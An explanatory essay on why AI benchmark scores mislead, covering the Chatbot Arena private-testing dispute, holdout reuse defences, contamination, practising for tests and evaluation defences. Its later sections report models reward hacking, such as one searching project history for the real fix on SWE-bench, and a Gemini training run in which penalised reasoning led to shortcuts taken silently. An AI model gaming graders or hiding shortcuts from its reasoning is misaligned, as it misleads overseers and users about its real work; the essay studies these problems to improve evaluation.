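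To see how much this could help, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a small model without telling Arena they were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Arena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the 17-point gap was noise. It estimated that private testing gives an advantage of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that this disappears as new votes come in. It also said its rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as Arena had room for.

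Arena is right that the 17-point gap could be noise. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, so two identical models would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time. But a developer benefits from the same noise when it picks the best of many versions. At that margin, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points above its true level. More votes would shrink both the noise and the advantage, so Arena's figure of 11 points is also plausible.

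The paper's larger estimates come from a simulation, and they conflict. In one passage, testing 10 versions adds about 100 points, while in another, testing 20 adds about 50. Arena objects that the researchers chose the amount of variation in the simulation arbitrarily. Neither number is a reliable estimate of what Meta gained.

Both sides had something at stake. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and Arena needs the cooperation of the large laboratories. Arena sensibly promised that if a developer tests more than ten models in parallel, the published score will be marked "provisional" until the model receives 2,000 new votes. Those votes played no part in choosing the model, so they aren't inflated by any luck that helped it get chosen.

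According to an Arena statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the Llama 4 model on the leaderboard was a version customised to appeal to human voters, and Meta should have made this clearer. That version may really have been better at winning votes, but it wasn't the model that people could download, so collecting new votes on it wouldn't have fixed the problem.

### How often can a laboratory reuse a held-out set?

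A held-out set gives an unbiased score the first time a developer uses it. If the developer then changes the model because of that score and retests it on the same set, the set has influenced the model. Statisticians call this adaptive reuse, and in theory it can bias the score much more than picking the best of several finished models does.

Someone who knows nothing about a subject can still score above 50% on a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions with secret answers, if they can submit many sets of answers and see the total score of each. If they submit 100 random sets, the best will score about 54%. They can do better by reversing every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, so that those sets are also right slightly more often than wrong, and then taking a majority vote on each question. The result will score about 60% on this test, but it would still score 50% on new questions. With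 400 random sets, the score on this test would be about 69%.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes limiting what a developer learns from each test. Its method, Thresholdout, compares a model's results on the training data with its results on the held-out set. If the two are close, the developer learns only that they are close. If they aren't, the developer gets the held-out result with random noise added. The developer can then run a very large number of tests on the same held-out set, as long as they don't overfit too many times.

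In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) designed a simpler rule for competitions. The leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise it repeats the old one. With a margin of 1 point and a previous best of 70%, a submission that scores 70.6% still shows as 70%, so the entrant can't learn anything from small fluctuations. The possible error grows with the square root of the number of submissions under ordinary scoring, but more slowly than the logarithm of that number under the Ladder. When Blum and Hardt deliberately attacked both kinds of leaderboard, the ordinary one quickly became inaccurate, while the Ladder had only a small bias.

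Real competitors seldom behave like the attacker. Blum and Hardt also tried the Ladder on the submissions to a contest on the competition site Kaggle and found that little overfitting had occurred there, even with ordinary scoring.

The strongest counter-evidence comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers had used to compare image-recognition models for almost a decade. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models stayed in nearly the same order, and those that had gained most on the old test also gained on the new one. If years of reuse had produced false progress, the newest models should have lost their lead. The researchers think accuracy fell because the new photographs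 were slightly harder.

This result is reassuring about reusing a test, but it may not fully apply to language models. The standard ImageNet test has 50,000 photographs, while many agent evals have fewer than 500 tasks. With a hundredth of the tasks, the standard error is ten times as large, so choosing the highest-scoring model selects much more for luck. ImageNet researchers also mostly trained on the same fixed set of photographs, whereas a language model's developer can choose new training data after seeing which questions the model gets wrong.

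### Finding leaked questions

Developers usually look for contamination as DeepSeek did, by searching the training data for strings of words that also appear in the test. The length of the string matters. A search for any four matching words would flag harmless phrases such as "what is the value", and a search for 30 would miss a question with one word changed. Even a well-chosen length misses paraphrases. Take these two invented questions:

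- "A shop sells pens in packs of 12. How many packs does a school need for 150 pupils?"
- "Pens come in boxes of a dozen. If 150 students each need one, how many boxes should the school order?"

They have the same answer and no long string of words in common.

Contamination is often an accident. Lambert notes that the Tülu 3 team found test questions in several popular open datasets, including MATH problems in NuminaMath. Interconnects traces another case to OpenAI, which released a dataset containing some MATH test questions because it wasn't using them as a test itself. Other developers then trained on the dataset without knowing that it contained test questions.

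In a stranger case, researchers asked a released model to invent prompts for a synthetic dataset. The prompts matched questions in an eval called RewardBench for up to 13 words in a row. The model may have seen those questions in training, though Interconnects says that nobody is close to proving it. Training data can also end up in evals. RewardBench borrowed questions from earlier evals, one of which had taken questions from a popular training set.

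Outsiders who can't see the training data can check for memorisation by rewriting the test. They keep the type of problem and change the numbers, so that a memorised answer is wrong. Suppose a model scores 85% on 200 published problems and 70% on the rewritten versions. It may have memorised some answers, but the new numbers may also make the arithmetic harder. They can check by testing a model that finished training before the problems were published. If its score also drops by 15 points, the rewritten problems are simply harder. If it drops by only 2, memorisation is the better explanation for most of the first model's loss.

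Lambert describes a less direct sign of contamination in Alibaba's Qwen models. Their benchmark scores improved after reinforcement learning with random rewards, which teach a model nothing about mathematics. Lambert says that only contamination of the base model can explain this. That may be too strong, since training with random rewards could also make a model rely more on useful habits from pretraining. Either way, researchers who had tested new training methods only on Qwen models had to ask whether those methods had caused the gains.

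### Practising for the test

A developer can remove every test question from the training data and still train on thousands of questions like them. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They show that it makes comparisons between models misleading, though they don't consider it malpractice. Newer models did better on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, than older models trained with similar amounts of compute. When the researchers fine-tuned all the models on the same practice data for each test, most of the newer models' advantage disappeared.

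In a hypothetical example, an old model might score 45% on an eval and a new one 60%. If they score 63% and 64% after the same fine-tuning for the task, most of the 15-point gap came from how much each had already practised. The new model is still better for someone who wants to use it without fine-tuning, but the gap is weak evidence that its developer has found a better way to train models.

Singh and colleagues measured the effect of practice directly. They fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter base model three times and changed only the share of the training examples that came from Chatbot Arena. They then tested the results on ArenaHard, 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, with GPT-4o judging each answer against one from a fixed rival model:

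| Share of training examples from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, but general knowledge didn't improve. This matters for the leaderboard because the large developers get much more of this data than others. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it. Users also repeat prompts, and 7.3% of those that Cohere received from Arena in December 2024 reappeared word for word in January.

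LMArena reasonably objects that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of prompts and a language model as the judge, so the result doesn't show that a model would gain as much with human voters. MMLU is also a weak control, because nobody would expect practice at chatting to teach a model more facts. A better control would have been a different test of open-ended requests, with different judges.

### When practice is legitimate

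Yiyou Sun argues that chasing a score is fine when the tasks are worth doing, and the same argument applies to practising for an eval. If an eval consists of real contract reviews, a model that gets better at them by reviewing thousands of other contracts is more useful to its customers. The argument is convincing when the test closely resembles the work, but weaker when the model has learned something that only the test rewards, such as the answer length a particular judge prefers.

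The two can look the same on the original eval, so the developer needs other tests. Rerunning the same tasks, writing new tasks in the same format, and testing the same skill in a different way with a different grader should give different results depending on where a gain came from:

| Source of the gain | Same tasks, run again | New tasks, same format and grader | Same skill, different format and grader |
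|---|---|---|---|
| Luck between runs | Disappears | Disappears | Disappears |
| Leaked answers | Remains | Mostly disappears | Mostly disappears |
| Practice at the test's format | Remains | Remains | Mostly disappears |
| A weakness in the grader | Remains | Remains | Disappears |
| A useful skill | Remains | Remains | Mostly remains |

For the contract reviews, the last column could mean having lawyers who didn't write the rubric judge the model's work on contracts from another industry. Gains often come partly from better contract work and partly from fitting the rubric. If a model improves by 20 points on the original eval and by 8 on the lawyers' test, it has probably learned something about both. The two tests have different scales, though, so the developer can't conclude that exactly 40% of the gain was real.

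### Exploiting the grader

A model can also raise its score by satisfying the grader without doing the task. In programming, it might write code that only returns the answers the tests expect. Lambert reports that in 24% of attempts at SWE-bench tasks, one open model searched the project's saved history for the programmer's actual fix. When developers use such a grader in reinforcement learning, the shortcut earns a reward and becomes more common, which researchers call reward hacking.

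Mechanize argues that training on poor programming tasks has made models good at guessing what a test will check and prone to neglect everything else. Many tasks collected from the internet have tests that require details the prompt never mentions, as in the original SWE-bench. Training on these tasks rewards a model for guessing those details, but not for handling a user who accidentally pastes a whole document into a password box, because hardly anyone writes a test for that. Ege Erdil compares this to paying programmers a bonus for passing tests and judging them on nothing else.

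Erdil doesn't think models usually plan this. Sometimes a model's reasoning openly discusses what a hidden test might expect, but more often the model does what training has rewarded. In one of his examples, which has nothing to do with tests, a model runs a command that takes ten minutes and saves only the last ten lines of the output. When those lines don't contain what it needs, it runs the command again. He says models keep doing this even after repeated instructions to stop, and he believes it's because training rewarded them for using few tokens and didn't penalise them for wasting time.

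This interpretation comes from Mechanize, which sells better tasks as the solution. Its examples are easy to recognise, but they don't establish the cause. Erdil also says models are bad at imagining what users want, which could produce the same careless software even if every training task had been sound. A developer could tell the two explanations apart by training one copy of a model on the flawed tasks and another on repaired versions, then having people use the software each copy writes.

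### What happened when a penalty reached the reasoning

Google has published some evidence that penalising reward hacking wherever it appears, including in the model's written reasoning, can backfire. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the reasoning as well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the detailed figures in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

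During the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% fairly measures the increase in shortcuts, silent ones roughly quadrupled and openly discussed ones fell by only about 10%. So the model mostly stopped using hacking-related words, and anyone who judged the run by its reasoning would have thought the problem was going away.

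Google also looked at a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. The model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The evidence is limited because the run was small and wasn't part of any model Google released. Google gives this case as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Developers who follow this rule can still penalise shortcuts they find in the finished work.

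### What the defences stop and what they cost

None of the usual defences deals with every problem:

| Defence | What it mainly stops | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private tasks | Leaks into training data | Luck, practice and faulty graders | Outsiders can't check the tasks |
| Refreshed tasks | Memorised answers and overfitting to old tasks | Practice at the same format | New tasks, and scores that are hard to compare over time |
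| Separate development and final sets | Luck in choosing a checkpoint | Anything that affects both sets | Fewer tasks for daily decisions |
| Several unlike evals | Practice at one format, or a weakness in one grader | Skills that none of them tests | Compute and staff time |
| Reading transcripts | Exploiting the grader | Shortcuts that leave no visible sign | Expert time |
| Live use | Gains that don't help users | Rare failures, and flaws that users like | Delay, and risk to real users |

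Private tasks don't stay completely private when the model runs on its developer's own servers, because the developer receives every prompt. An evaluator can ask the developer to promise not to keep the prompts, but usually can't verify that it kept the promise. Replacing the tasks regularly limits how much a developer can gain from keeping them. At the $2,500 per task that Mercor reported for APEX, replacing 500 tasks would cost $1.25 million each time. The evaluator would also have to run some older models on the new tasks to find out whether the new tasks are harder than the old ones.

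A final set costs less, but it leaves fewer tasks for development. If a laboratory sets aside half of its 1,000 tasks, the standard error of a 70% score on the development set rises from 1.45 to 2.05 points, so the laboratory will make more wrong choices during development. It must also avoid checking the final set too often. A separate team could run that set and use something like the Ladder, telling the developers only when a model has beaten the previous best by a clear margin.

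Using several different kinds of eval is probably the best general protection against a model merely getting better at one test format. When Anthropic had AI agents repair flaws in small models, the improvements carried over to other tests only if the agents had used more than one benchmark to guide their work. But Lambert cites an estimate from Florian Brand that a thorough run of a modern suite of agent evals can cost more than $100,000, which is too much for a laboratory to spend on every checkpoint. It makes more sense to run a few cheap evals daily and the whole suite on the leading candidates.

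Lambert recommends preventing grader exploitation by removing the model's access to everything it doesn't need and running the final tests in a separate container that the model can't change. Someone still has to read transcripts to find unexpected shortcuts. Reading 200 transcripts at ten minutes each takes about 33 hours. A second model can read many more, but it adds to the cost and may miss a shortcut that the tested model never mentions. Cheng points out that Gemini models are better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning when told to. When a model can do this, a clean transcript is weaker evidence that it behaved well.

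Live use can reveal differences that benchmarks don't. When Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex came out in the same week of February 2026, their benchmark scores were so close that, according to Lambert, people had to work with both to tell which suited them. The day after Google announced Gemini 4 with impressive scores, Schoon (2026), in *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'*, covered a report that the model did worse in real use, which Google disputed. But one day of complaints can't show whether Google had over-optimised for benchmarks, because disappointed users are more likely to speak up and some may have been using prompts written for an older model. A company deciding whether to switch would learn more by trying both models on its own work for a few weeks, without telling the people who judge the results which model produced them.
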